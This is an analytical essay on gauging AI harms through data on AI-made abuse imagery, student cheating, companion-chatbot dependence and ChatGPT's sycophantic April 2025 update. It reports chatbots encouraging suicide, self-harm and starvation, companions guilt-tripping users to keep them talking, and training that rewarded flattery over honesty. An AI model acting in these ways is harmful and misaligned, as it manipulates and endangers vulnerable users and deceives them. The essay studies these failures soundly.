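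On these numbers, still images fell by about a third in 2025, and video accounted for all of the growth. The IWF's headline increase of 26,385% for video is correct, but it starts from a base of only 13 videos. The 14% rise in images and videos combined understates the growth, because it counts a video the same as a single picture. Of the AI-made videos, 65% fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other illegal videos. AI-made images were still only 1% of all the abuse images that the IWF acted on in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Images rose again in 2026, and if the second half of the year matches the first, the total will be about 80% above 2024's.

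The IWF campaigns for stricter regulation, so it has an interest in showing growth, but the known bias in its counting probably leads it to undercount AI-made images. Its analysts say they can often identify such an image only because they recognise the child and know the scene never happened. When they don't recognise the child, they may well record the image as a photograph, and this mistake becomes more likely as the software improves.

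Reports from children have risen along with the analysts' counts. British under-18s can use a service called Report Remove to ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down, and since 2025 they have been able to say that they think an image is fake. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* gives 397 reports of suspected fakes in all of 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026. Growing familiarity with the new option could explain part of the rise, and not every image met the legal definition of abuse material.

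The October 2023 study was a fairly good warning. It was public and specific, and it came about 26 months before the end of the period in which NCMEC labelled its 158,000 AI-made files. Many of those files must have arrived earlier, so the lead time was at most 26 months or so. In July 2024 the IWF warned that advances in AI would rapidly increase the amount, severity and sophistication of the material. The Japan Times reported that IWF analysts found 1,286 AI-made videos in the first half of 2025, compared with two a year earlier.

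Governments were slower. In February 2025, 16 months after the first IWF study, Britain announced a new offence of making, possessing or supplying AI tools designed to produce abuse images. The bill was still before the House of Lords in March 2026. At that time the EU was still negotiating a similar ban, and no US federal law explicitly covered such tools.

### What a usable report needs

A better form would replace the single box with separate categories. Childlight wants distinct labels for wholly synthetic images, altered pictures of identifiable children, and material that mixes real and synthetic elements. Those labels alone would not have clarified Amazon's reports, which involved no synthetic images. The form also needs to record whether a user generated, uploaded or requested an image, or whether the company found it in training data.

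A report also needs an origin, such as an account or a web address. Without one, police can't look for an offender, and a statistician can't tell whether a thousand reports reflect a thousand users or one scan. NCMEC lists Amazon's AI division, xAI and the chatbot company Character Technologies among the firms whose 2025 reports mostly lacked enough information to show where the offence took place. It saw significant improvement from Amazon and xAI in early 2026. Amazon has now given NCMEC the web addresses of its 4,376 confirmed items.

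Duplicates inflate the counts of reported material. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies submitted in 2025 were unique. Pictures of one child have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Hashes can remove most repeats of an existing photograph, but they help less with AI-made material, because one person can generate hundreds of different pictures of the same child. A count of the children depicted, where analysts can identify them, would be harder to inflate.

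The last requirement, a stable method of detection, is the hardest to meet, because companies ought to improve their scanners and legislatures sometimes change what companies must report. Online platforms' reports of child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, and NCMEC attributes the increase to a 2024 law that made such reports mandatory. A company that changes its scanner can keep its figures comparable by running the old and new versions on the same sample and publishing the difference in results.

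Without something like that, the next CyberTipline figures could mislead in the opposite direction. Amazon says it has improved its scanning in 2026 to cut false positives substantially, so AI-related reports could fall by about a million this year even if offenders do nothing differently. That would look like a collapse in AI-related abuse, even though the IWF found more AI-made images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025.

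## Cheating by students

The first evidence of students cheating with AI came from informal polls and web traffic, because no hotline collects reports of cheating. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, just before exams at many American universities. In an online poll that the student newspaper The Stanford Daily ran in January, about 17% of the Stanford students who answered said they had used ChatGPT for their autumn coursework or exams. Most of those users had wanted help with ideas and outlines, and only about 5% of the users had handed in ChatGPT's text with little or no editing. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks that month and lifted the ban in May.

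Similarweb estimated that visits to ChatGPT's website fell by nearly 10% in June 2023 and by about as much again in July, during the summer holidays, and US traffic picked up when schools reopened. If students make up a share $s$ of visits and cut their use by a fraction $c$, while everyone else's use stays the same, traffic falls by $s \times c$. A 10% dip could mean that a tenth of visits came from students who all stopped, or that a fifth came from students who halved their use. An iPhone app launched in May also drew some people away from the website. Still, because traffic recovered in the autumn, school holidays are the most likely explanation, and a dip this large means that students were heavy users.

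A drop in AI use during the summer holidays is not evidence that students were cheating, because students who ask for an explanation of photosynthesis stop in July just as those who request whole essays do.

### What American pupils admit to

Victor Lee and Denise Pope, education researchers at Stanford, had survey answers from before ChatGPT existed. Challenge Success, a school-reform nonprofit that Pope co-founded, asks high school students about specific acts, such as copying from a classmate, without using the word "cheating". Lee, Pope and colleagues compared anonymous answers from three schools before and after the release, and reported in *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024) that cheating had stayed fairly stable. They had already described it as level or slightly down to Spector (2023), in *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?*

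These findings came while ChatGPT was still new to many teenagers. Piedmont Exedra's *High school cheating increase from ChatGPT?* (2024) noted that in a Pew survey in autumn 2023, nearly a third of American teenagers had never heard of ChatGPT and another 44% had heard only a little. But later surveys had similar results. *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026), which covered 4,354 students at six schools a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, again found no change in the pattern. In the education magazine Kappan, Lee, Pope and their colleague Sarah Miles added that nine in ten students did not report having AI write a whole paper.

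One weakness is that cheating was already common. Older research that the three cite found that more than 80% of high school students cheat in some way, which leaves little room for that share to rise. The share also wouldn't change if a student who used to copy an occasional answer started having a chatbot do all his homework.

Questions about how often pupils do each thing are more sensitive, and in winter 2024 Challenge Success began asking about chatbots as an unauthorised aid. Its *When AI Replaces the Friend Who “Helped” With Chemistry Homework* (2026) reports that such use had risen slightly by autumn 2025, while copying homework and working together when told to work alone had both fallen. Pupils seem to have replaced some help from classmates with help from chatbots. The surveyed schools are not a random sample, since schools that work with a nonprofit on student stress and cheating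 may be unusually attentive to both.

More recently, nearly 60% of American teenagers told Pew that students at their school use chatbots to cheat somewhat or very often, according to Small (2026), in *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now ‘Normal’*. This sounds worse than Pew's earlier results, but the question was about other students, so a whole class could say yes because of one well-known cheat.

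### British surveys and misconduct records

The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, polls about a thousand full-time undergraduates each year on their use of AI. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) reported a jump in the share who used it for assessed work, and *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that nearly all the students polled now do.

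| HEPI survey | Used AI for any purpose | Used AI for assessed work | Put unedited AI text in assessed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 66% | 53% | 3% |
| 2025 | 92% | 88% | 8% |
| 2026 | 95% | 94% | 12% |

The middle column is a poor measure of cheating, because the most common use in 2026 was having a concept explained (61%) and some courses now require students to use AI. HEPI also changed its polling firm after the first survey and has added new answer options, which can raise the total. The figure in the last column is closer to what worries teachers, and it quadrupled in two years, though about 15% of students in 2026 considered the practice acceptable.

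Asking students outright whether they cheat has an obvious drawback. Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, got round it with a list experiment. One group of students saw six harmless statements, such as whether they wear glasses for reading, and reported only how many were true. A second group saw the same six plus a seventh, that they had used AI to cheat on a university assessment in the past 12 months. Nobody reveals an answer to any single statement, but the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who cheated:

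$$\hat p=\bar Y_{\text{seven statements}}-\bar Y_{\text{six statements}}$$

The result was 22% for the academic year 2023–24. The list method is worth the trouble because it can detect cheating that students won't admit to directly. In an earlier study in Vietnam, which Newton used as a model, 9.6% of students admitted cheating with ChatGPT when asked directly, while the list method gave 23.7%. But the anonymity also makes the estimate less precise. If each harmless statement were as likely to be true as false, two groups of 350 would give a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points either way. Newton also let students decide for themselves what counts as cheating.

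University records give a far smaller number. The Guardian's *Revealed* (2025) drew on freedom-of-information requests to 155 British universities, 131 of which supplied at least some data. Proven cases of AI cheating rose from 1.6 per 1,000 students in 2022–23 to 5.1 in 2023–24, and figures up to May suggested about 7.5 for 2024–25. Proven cases of ordinary plagiarism were on course to fall from 15.2 per 1,000 in 2023–24 to about 8.5 in 2024–25.

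Together, the two offences were on course to fall by about a fifth, from 20.3 cases per 1,000 students to 16.0, while AI use in assessed work became almost universal. It is much more likely that students moved from an offence universities can prove to one they mostly can't than that they became more honest. A marker can compare a plagiarised paragraph with its source, but a chatbot's paragraph has no source to find. Peter Scarfe, a psychologist at the University of Reading, told the newspaper that suspected AI use is "near impossible to prove". He and his colleagues had submitted AI-written work to their own university's assessments, and 94% of it went undetected.

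If Newton's 22% is right, about 43 students cheated with AI in 2023–24 for every proven case. If the true share was only 5%, there were still about ten. The growth in cases is just as hard to interpret, because more than a quarter of the responding universities did not yet record AI misuse as a separate category in 2023–24. Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* (2024) had already found that suspected cases had risen as much as fifteenfold at some leading universities, and blamed "patchy record-keeping" for part of the confusion. A university that starts looking will find more cases, much as Amazon's scans multiplied reports to the CyberTipline.

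### Conversation logs

AI companies can see what students type, which should help them study cheating. In April 2025 Anthropic published a study of how university students use Claude. Its researchers started with a million conversations from accounts with university email addresses and kept 574,740 academic ones from an 18-day period, The Decoder reported. They used Claude to classify users as students or staff, and Anthropic's Clio tool to group the conversations by topic and style. Computer science students accounted for 38.6% of the sample but only 5.4% of American students, so the results describe a technical group of early users.

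About 47% of the conversations were "direct", meaning the student sought an answer or a piece of text with little back-and-forth. *Anthropic on how university students are using generative AI* (2025), a blog post by an economics lecturer, quotes some of the worrying examples. Students asked for answers to multiple-choice questions on machine learning and for rewrites of business texts that would get past plagiarism detection.

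The second request is hard to defend. The first could come from someone taking a test or from someone revising with last year's paper, and the two conversations would look identical. A log doesn't include the assignment's rules or the work the student handed in. The lecturer pointed out that "direct" also covers using the chatbot as a search engine, which he encourages his students to do with a course tutor. A long, collaborative exchange may also involve cheating, since a student could use it to disguise someone else's essay.

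So the true rate of cheating could be above or below 47%. Anthropic could estimate it better by comparing the same students' requests in exam weeks and ordinary weeks, but a rise in direct questions before an exam might just be students revising, and only the teacher knows what was allowed.

### AI-text detectors

Detectors estimate AI use from the finished work. Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities already used, added an AI detector in April 2023. The program breaks an essay into overlapping passages, estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote each sentence, and reports the share of the text that appears to be AI-written. A year later, after checking more than 200 million papers, Turnitin announced that about 11% contained at least 20% AI writing and about 3% contained at least 80%.

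These percentages include any text that resembles a model's output, whether or not the teacher had permitted AI use. They also miss a good deal of AI-written text. The Guardian found dozens of TikTok videos advertising tools that "humanise" chatbot prose to get it past detectors. A trend in detections therefore reflects changes in these tools and in the detector, as well as in students' behaviour.

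Turnitin put its false positive rate below 1% for papers with at least 20% detected AI writing. Taking 1% as the rate, and supposing that 90% of papers are honest, about 0.9% of all papers would be wrongly flagged. That is roughly one in twelve of the 11% that the detector flagged, a far better precision than in the earlier examples of rare misuse, because AI writing is common. But students write many papers. Someone who submits 20 honest essays, each with an independent 1% risk, has a chance of

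$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 18\%$$

of at least one false flag. Newton considers the risk of false positives unacceptably high, since nobody can independently check a detector's verdict. The errors also fall unevenly: Lee, Pope and Miles cite research in which detectors disproportionately flagged people still learning English. In HEPI's 2026 survey, 42% of students said that the risk of an accusation made them less likely to use AI. One wrote of avoiding certain words in essays in case they looked like a chatbot's.

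### Homework and exam results

Cheating matters partly because it is unfair to other students, and partly because the cheat doesn't learn. The second harm does not depend on any rule. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied it in a county in central China, where the education bureau surveyed 26,811 pupils aged roughly 12 to 18 in June 2025 and asked when each had first used generative AI. About 80% had used it. The researchers matched the answers to up to three years of homework and closed-book exams, and compared changes in the two groups' scores:

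$$\text{effect}=(\text{users after}-\text{users before})-(\text{non-users after}-\text{non-users before})$$

Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and the time they spent on an assignment had dropped from 64 minutes to 45, but their monthly exam scores had fallen by 20%. Scores on the entrance exams for high school and college fell more slowly, because those exams cover several years of material, but after two years they had fallen by 24% and 18% respectively.

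The main reason to doubt the result is that the pupils chose for themselves whether to use AI. A boy who loses interest in school might start using a chatbot and stop revising in the same month, and the method would attribute his lower scores to the chatbot. Strömberg and colleagues reply that users and non-users had almost identical scores beforehand, and that only five pupils who weren't using AI saw their scores fall by as much as 20% over six months. That is a good answer, but the start dates are self-reported and the effect is startlingly large at 1.4 standard deviations. It is about half that when measured within single subjects, where scores vary more. The results come from one county and need to be repeated elsewhere before anyone relies on the exact size of the effect.

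An experiment supports this direction. Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand Turkish high school students maths practice, some with a chatbot that would supply answers. According to Strömberg and colleagues' summary, the students with the chatbot did better on the practice problems but scored 17% lower on a closed-book exam. Stephenson and Armstrong describe a trial in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients. Those with AI support but no feedback from a lecturer scored lowest and were the most confident, while those with both did best.

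AI can also help students learn. Kestin and colleagues found that Harvard physics students learned more in less time from a purpose-built AI tutor than from an active-learning class. The Chinese data fit this better than the headline result suggests, because AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. About 81% of the AI users finished homework faster than even the fastest non-users, which suggests that AI was doing it for them. *AI is changing how students learn* (McQuiston, 2025) reported a similar split among college students, most of whom used AI for quick answers unless their professors steered them toward deeper use.

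### Rule-breaking or weaker learning

The people who publicly raised the alarm about cheating in early 2023 have a decent case. If Newton's estimate is roughly right, AI cheating was common at British universities by summer 2024, about a year and a half after the first bans. Schools could also act on the warning by no longer trusting unsupervised work. Casey Cuny, an English teacher in California, told Fortune (2025) that teachers must now assume AI has done any work they send home, and his students do most of their writing in class. In HEPI's latest survey, 65% of students said their assessments had changed a lot because of AI. Cheating matters however much students learn, because a degree is supposed to certify what its holder can do, and an honest student who gets a lower mark than a chatbot has a real grievance.

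Against this, Lee and Pope can say that their surveys did not find the predicted rise in cheating, and that fear of it led to false accusations. The preoccupation with rules also diverted attention from learning. An assistant professor of school psychology made this point in Fortune (2026), arguing that it matters whether students learned anything, not only whether they use AI to cheat. A pupil who is allowed to use a chatbot can skip the thinking just as completely as one who isn't, and it won't appear in misconduct records. Even when students replace a classmate with a chatbot and the cheating rate stays the same, some learning may be lost, because the friend who explains the chemistry homework learns by explaining it.

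The second argument is stronger on what the early data missed, because neither the summer dip nor the first polls measured learning. Anthropic's study came closer. It found that students most often had Claude do creative and analytical work, and it warned that AI might become a crutch. But it came out in April 2025, when AI use in the Chinese county was already close to its June level of 80%. The Turkish experiment first circulated in July 2024, so it gave perhaps a year's notice, and its warning was far more specific.

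Data from early users would have correctly shown that AI use lowered exam scores, but would have overstated the later loss by about half. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that five months of AI use lowered pupils' exam scores by about 25% in early 2023 but only about 16% by June 2025, possibly because pupils or teachers adapted.

The schools had a better warning available in their own systems. The county's homework platform recorded when each pupil opened and submitted an assignment, so a teacher could have seen marks rising while working time fell sharply, and could have set a short supervised test to find out why. That would have taken weeks, whereas the full loss took two years to show up in entrance exam results. It also would not have required anyone to read a pupil's conversations or prove that a rule was broken.

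## Emotional dependence on companion chatbots

No supervised test shows whether a chatbot has left someone lonelier, and the early evidence came mostly from what users wrote about themselves. Many of them used Luka's Replika, a companion chatbot (one offered or used as a friend, partner or confidant). Replika dates from 2017 and had more than 10 million users by 2022, so its first users had years of experience with it before most people had tried ChatGPT.

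### Replika's early users

For *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) collected posts from r/Replika, a public Reddit forum. They searched for words related to mental health, such as "lonely", "therapist" and "panic attack", and discarded posts about other topics. That left 582 posts from 500 usernames, written between June 2017 and April 2021.

The researchers used grounded theory, a method that builds categories from the material instead of testing a hypothesis. Two of them labelled 90 posts, incident by incident, and grouped the labels into broader codes such as "Missing Replika" and "Replika making threats". One of the two then coded every post. Two colleagues independently coded batches of 20 posts, and the team met weekly to discuss disagreements until they reached consensus.

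They found a pattern of emotional dependence, an excessive attachment that continues even when it causes distress. It differed from a compulsion to check social media because users believed that Replika had needs of its own, which some put ahead of their own. Replika told people that it was lonely and had missed them. One user felt guilty for neglecting a Replika, imagining her waiting by the phone. Another deleted theirs after it "began to cry", then asked the forum how to deal with the guilt. When Luka moved many free features into a paid subscription in late 2020, users wrote about losing friends and romantic partners, and some who could not afford to pay mentioned self-harm.

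Some posts included screenshots of Replika encouraging suicide, eating disorders, self-harm or violence. One user asked whether they should cut themselves, and Replika said yes. Another asked whether it would be a good thing if they killed themselves, and Replika answered, "it would, yes". Some users found such replies funny, but one who was close to self-harm and had no "real people" to talk to wrote that Replika was making things worse.

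A survey from the same period had much more positive results. In late 2021, Maples, Cerit and colleagues questioned 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month, and reported the results in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024). Thirty students wrote, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. About 63% reported some benefit. In the larger comparison group, 23% said Replika had stimulated their relationships with other people, while 8% said it had displaced them. The paper quotes only one respondent who felt dependent on it.

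Neither study shows how common help or harm was. Laestadius and colleagues counted 218 posts with negative experiences and 144 with positive ones, but their search terms selected for people in difficulty. Maples and colleagues emailed a random selection of users, but those users chose whether to reply, and the one-month minimum excluded anyone who quickly gave up on the app. The survey could include people who believe Replika saved their lives but not anyone who died, and nobody knows what the thirty students would have done without the app.

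The studies show that companion chatbots helped some users and that some became dependent on them, and they give some indication of how. Laestadius and colleagues found suicidal users who said Replika had helped them, one of whom called it a "lifeline". Most of the lonely users whose posts they studied had been lonely before downloading it, and 90% of the students Maples and colleagues surveyed were lonely by a standard scale. A chatbot that is always available and seems to care may comfort such people, and may be hard for them to leave for the same reason.

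### ChatGPT's heaviest users

OpenAI could study people who never post about their chatbots. With researchers at the MIT Media Lab, it ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, without anyone reading them. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) describes a two-stage system. Five broad classifiers first checked for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence. If any of them gave a positive result, up to twenty narrower classifiers checked for specific behaviour, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name.

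The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Each day, the researchers classed the 1,000 users who had sent the most voice messages as heavy users and kept them in that group for the rest of the study. They compared this group with a random sample of voice users and surveyed both, receiving 4,076 responses. The two groups' answers hardly differed. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority in either group did.

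The conversations differed more, most of all among the heavy users. For the roughly 6,000 who spoke mainly English, Phang and colleagues calculated how often each person's conversations triggered each classifier. The typical heavy user triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1% of conversations or never. Only the top tenth triggered a given classifier regularly, and a few people triggered it in more than half of their conversations.

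An average hides a group that small. Suppose that 990 users have emotional conversations 1% of the time and ten users have them 50% of the time. The average share is

$$\frac{990\times 1\%+10\times 50\%}{1{,}000}\approx 1.5\%$$

If the ten users become far more absorbed and their share rises to 80%, the average rises to only 1.8%. It would rise just as much if the other 990 went from 1% to 1.3%, which would not cause concern. A company has to look at the users with the highest shares, and follow the same people over time, to notice the change in the ten.

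OpenAI did both for about three months. For heavy users with at least 14 days of activity, it fitted a line to the daily share of conversations that triggered each classifier. Most of the lines were flat or falling, but a small group of users had rising ones. OpenAI could not tell from the logs whether ChatGPT had caused the increase or whether something in the users' lives had, such as a divorce. The figures also can't be used to estimate how common such users are, because OpenAI chose the people it studied for their heavy use. But ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so if one in a thousand showed this pattern, that would be more than 400,000 people.

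### The 28-day trial

To test cause and effect, the same team ran a randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team randomly assigned each participant to one of three kinds of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice) and one of three kinds of task (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice), making nine groups of about 109 people.

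The researchers used short questionnaire scales, such as 1 to 4 or 1 to 5, to measure loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic (compulsive) use. The table gives their regression coefficients. A plus sign means a higher score at the end of the trial, after adjusting for the earlier score. The first three rows also adjust for time spent with the chatbot.

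| Comparison | Loneliness | Socialising | Dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, against text | −0.04 | Not given | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, against text | −0.03 | +0.03 (may be chance) | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics, against free choice | +0.03 | Not given | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

All of these effects are small. Average dependence was also low when the researchers first measured it, at 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1. They took that measurement after a week of use, so they would have missed any earlier change.

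The last row attracted the most concern, but it covers the one factor that the trial did not randomise, which was how heavily participants used ChatGPT. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged almost 28. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have both talked to ChatGPT more and become lonelier, and adjusting for loneliness at the start would not correct for this. The association was also modest. Total use had a correlation of −0.217 with the change in socialising, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in that change between people.

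The apparent advantage of voice should also be interpreted cautiously. People with the engaging voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, about 40% longer than the 4.4 minutes for text. The voice itself probably caused some of this extra use, so adjusting for time removes part of its effect and weakens the fair comparison that random assignment provided. The difference in time is a more direct result of the experiment. Among the heaviest tenth of users, the most common condition was the engaging voice with a free choice of topic.

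By the end of the month, participants as a whole were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues did not include a group without a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain either result.

### Emotional use of Claude

Anthropic published its own count three months later in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). It classed 2.9% of a sample of about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025 as "affective", a category that covers relationship advice, coaching and counselling as well as companionship. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of the sample. In most kinds of supportive conversation, users' language became slightly more positive by the end.

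These percentages are reassuring about the typical conversation but almost useless for detecting dependence. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reports an average of no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any affective category. Anthropic reasonably treats this as evidence that a few heavy users did not drive its results. But a sample with roughly one conversation per person cannot show whether someone asked for advice once or returns every night. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not analyzed individual users and had not yet studied dependence.

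Claude is also an odd place to look for companionship, since Anthropic trains it to discourage romantic roleplay and allows only adults to use it. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* describes a later Anthropic analysis of a million conversations, which found that about 6% asked for personal advice. The later category includes questions about careers and personal finance, so the figure does not mean that emotional use had doubled.

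### Longer studies

The first year-long results come from Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented or celebrity characters, mostly created by other users. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the service intensively at first tended to do so later and also used it more for companionship. But 108 of the 439 had stopped using it by then.

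How much people initially used Character.AI did not directly predict their well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for initial well-being and later use. But early use predicted later use, which was associated with less time spent with other people in person, and less in-person time was associated with lower well-being. The indirect association between early use and well-being through later use was weak, at about −0.03 standard deviations for each standard deviation of initial intensity.

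Zhang and colleagues measured the last three links (later use, time with people and well-being) in the same survey, so cause and effect could run the other way. A person who becomes depressed may see friends less and talk to a chatbot instead. Intensive users were also less likely to return for the second survey. The researchers adjusted for observed differences, but the second survey may still have missed some of the people most at risk.

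*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that assigned 183 people either to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is decent evidence that companion chatbots don't hook everyone who tries them. It is much weaker evidence about the small group at the top of OpenAI's distribution, because a sample of 183 might include only one or two of them.

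### The Character.AI lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he had killed himself as a result of long and intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. A wave of further suits followed (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Character.AI and Google settled Garcia's case in January 2026 (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*), so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the death.

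Kentucky sued the company that same month, and in October its attorney general released an unredacted version of the complaint. It describes chatbots in 2025 encouraging self-harm and telling a user who felt bad about their appearance to starve. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of these chats are unclear, and they could include deliberate attempts to provoke a bad answer. One item, a user's March 2025 email to the company's help centre, looks more like an ordinary warning signal. The user reported that a chatbot had turned aggressive and told them to throw themselves off a bridge.

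Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had already voluntarily restricted some features for minors, but 40 state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the limits were incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Several states began investigating the company only after the 2024 lawsuit.

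Zhang and colleagues cite a nationally representative survey by Robb and Mann, published in 2025, in which roughly three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month. These figures don't show how many teenagers were dependent on a chatbot, or how many would have been just as lonely without one.

### How much warning there was

Laestadius and colleagues published their Replika study in December 2022, 22 months before Garcia's lawsuit and between two and three years before the survey of teenagers. But a report of an earlier death came only three months after the study. Maples and colleagues cite this report, published in the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* in March 2023, in which a widow blamed her husband's death on his conversations with a chatbot called Eliza.

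The evidence supports only the claim that researchers had publicly described chatbots encouraging self-harm almost two years before the best-known case reached a court. None of these intervals measures how far ahead of emotional dependence the warnings came, because a lawsuit concerns one person and the survey measured use rather than dependence. OpenAI's October 2025 figures on ChatGPT users in crisis are not an independent measure, because they came from the company's own logs.

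The warning was specific enough for a developer to act on. Laestadius and colleagues pointed out that a chatbot has no needs, so it doesn't have to make emotional demands, and they criticised Luka for leaving users unsure whether Replika was sentient. The warning was much less useful to parents, even though the most prominent lawsuits were about children. Reddit posts rarely reveal a writer's age, and Maples and colleagues surveyed only adults. Among the later studies, participants in the ChatGPT trial had an average age of about 40, and both Anthropic's study and the year-long Character.AI survey covered only adults.

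A sceptic can fairly object that somebody predicts dependence for every new medium. Robert Kraut, one of the researchers on the Character.AI survey, asked in 1998 whether the internet reduced people's social involvement and well-being. Other researchers argued that going online helped people form friendships, and researchers now debate the same two hypotheses about chatbots. Heavy use need not be harmful either. Fang and colleagues cite research in which deeply involved video gamers fared better than lonely people who played casually. If experts issue the same warning every time, the fact that it came true for some users of one product is weak evidence that they had detected a problem in the data.

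This objection is strong against the general prediction that companion chatbots will make people lonely, since the measured effects are small, their direction is uncertain, and word games were more habit-forming. But it is a poor answer to the behaviour shown in the Replika posts, because earlier media did not answer a suicidal person's question with encouragement or tell their users that leaving would hurt them. That behaviour was not confined to Replika. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes an audit of six leading companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with tactics such as guilt and the fear of missing out, which kept people talking for longer. A company could count such messages in its own logs and remove them without first deciding whether artificial friendship is good for people.

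## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and users' delusions

In April 2025, OpenAI released a harmful update to ChatGPT, partly on the basis of data on how often people came back to it. The new version was extremely sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with users and flatter them. This is dangerous for someone who is developing a delusion, a false belief that resists evidence, because a sycophantic chatbot praises the belief when a friend would probably object to it.

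### From the March emails to the rollback

OpenAI published its own account a week after the release. The *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) begins with earlier events and draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

In March 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders received a burst of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI couldn't tell from the emails how common such conversations were, and it had no other way of knowing because its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not for psychological distress.

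Engineers preparing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, made many versions and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to random groups of users and comparing how the groups behaved. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

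The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought it felt off, because it prolonged conversations too much and its praise was excessive. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), however, says that some expert testers found the model's behaviour "slightly off" but that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The difference matters because managers can overrule a vague unease more easily than a named problem. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users who tried it had liked it.

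OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

Data from the first days of general use exposed the flattery. But the complaints came from people it annoyed, and anyone it had convinced had no reason to complain. The remedy was also incomplete, because OpenAI went back to a late-March version, called GG, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI chose GG because an older version would have lacked improvements in maths, science and coding.

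HH was available for only about four days, so it can't explain the emails in March or the cases that began after the rollback. Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, had used ChatGPT for emails and work for nearly two years. His *Amended Complaint* (2025) against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT induced delusions in him in May 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died.

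### Why users' approval misled OpenAI

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

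In simplified form, an answer's total score is

$$R=(1-w)\,r_{\text{main}}+w\,r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

where $w$ is the weight on users' ratings. Suppose someone announces that he has found a formula that will break the internet. A sceptical answer might score 0.8 on the main signal but only 0.3 on expected ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. With $w=0.2$ the sceptical answer wins by 0.70 to 0.58. With $w=0.5$ the flattering one wins by 0.70 to 0.55. The numbers are invented, but they show how training can switch from honesty to flattery without anyone intending it. In this example the switch comes when $w$ passes one third.

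The A/B test was a poor check on this because it also used thumbs-up ratings. A model that has learned to earn approval will usually get it, so a good result was weak evidence that the answers were good for people.

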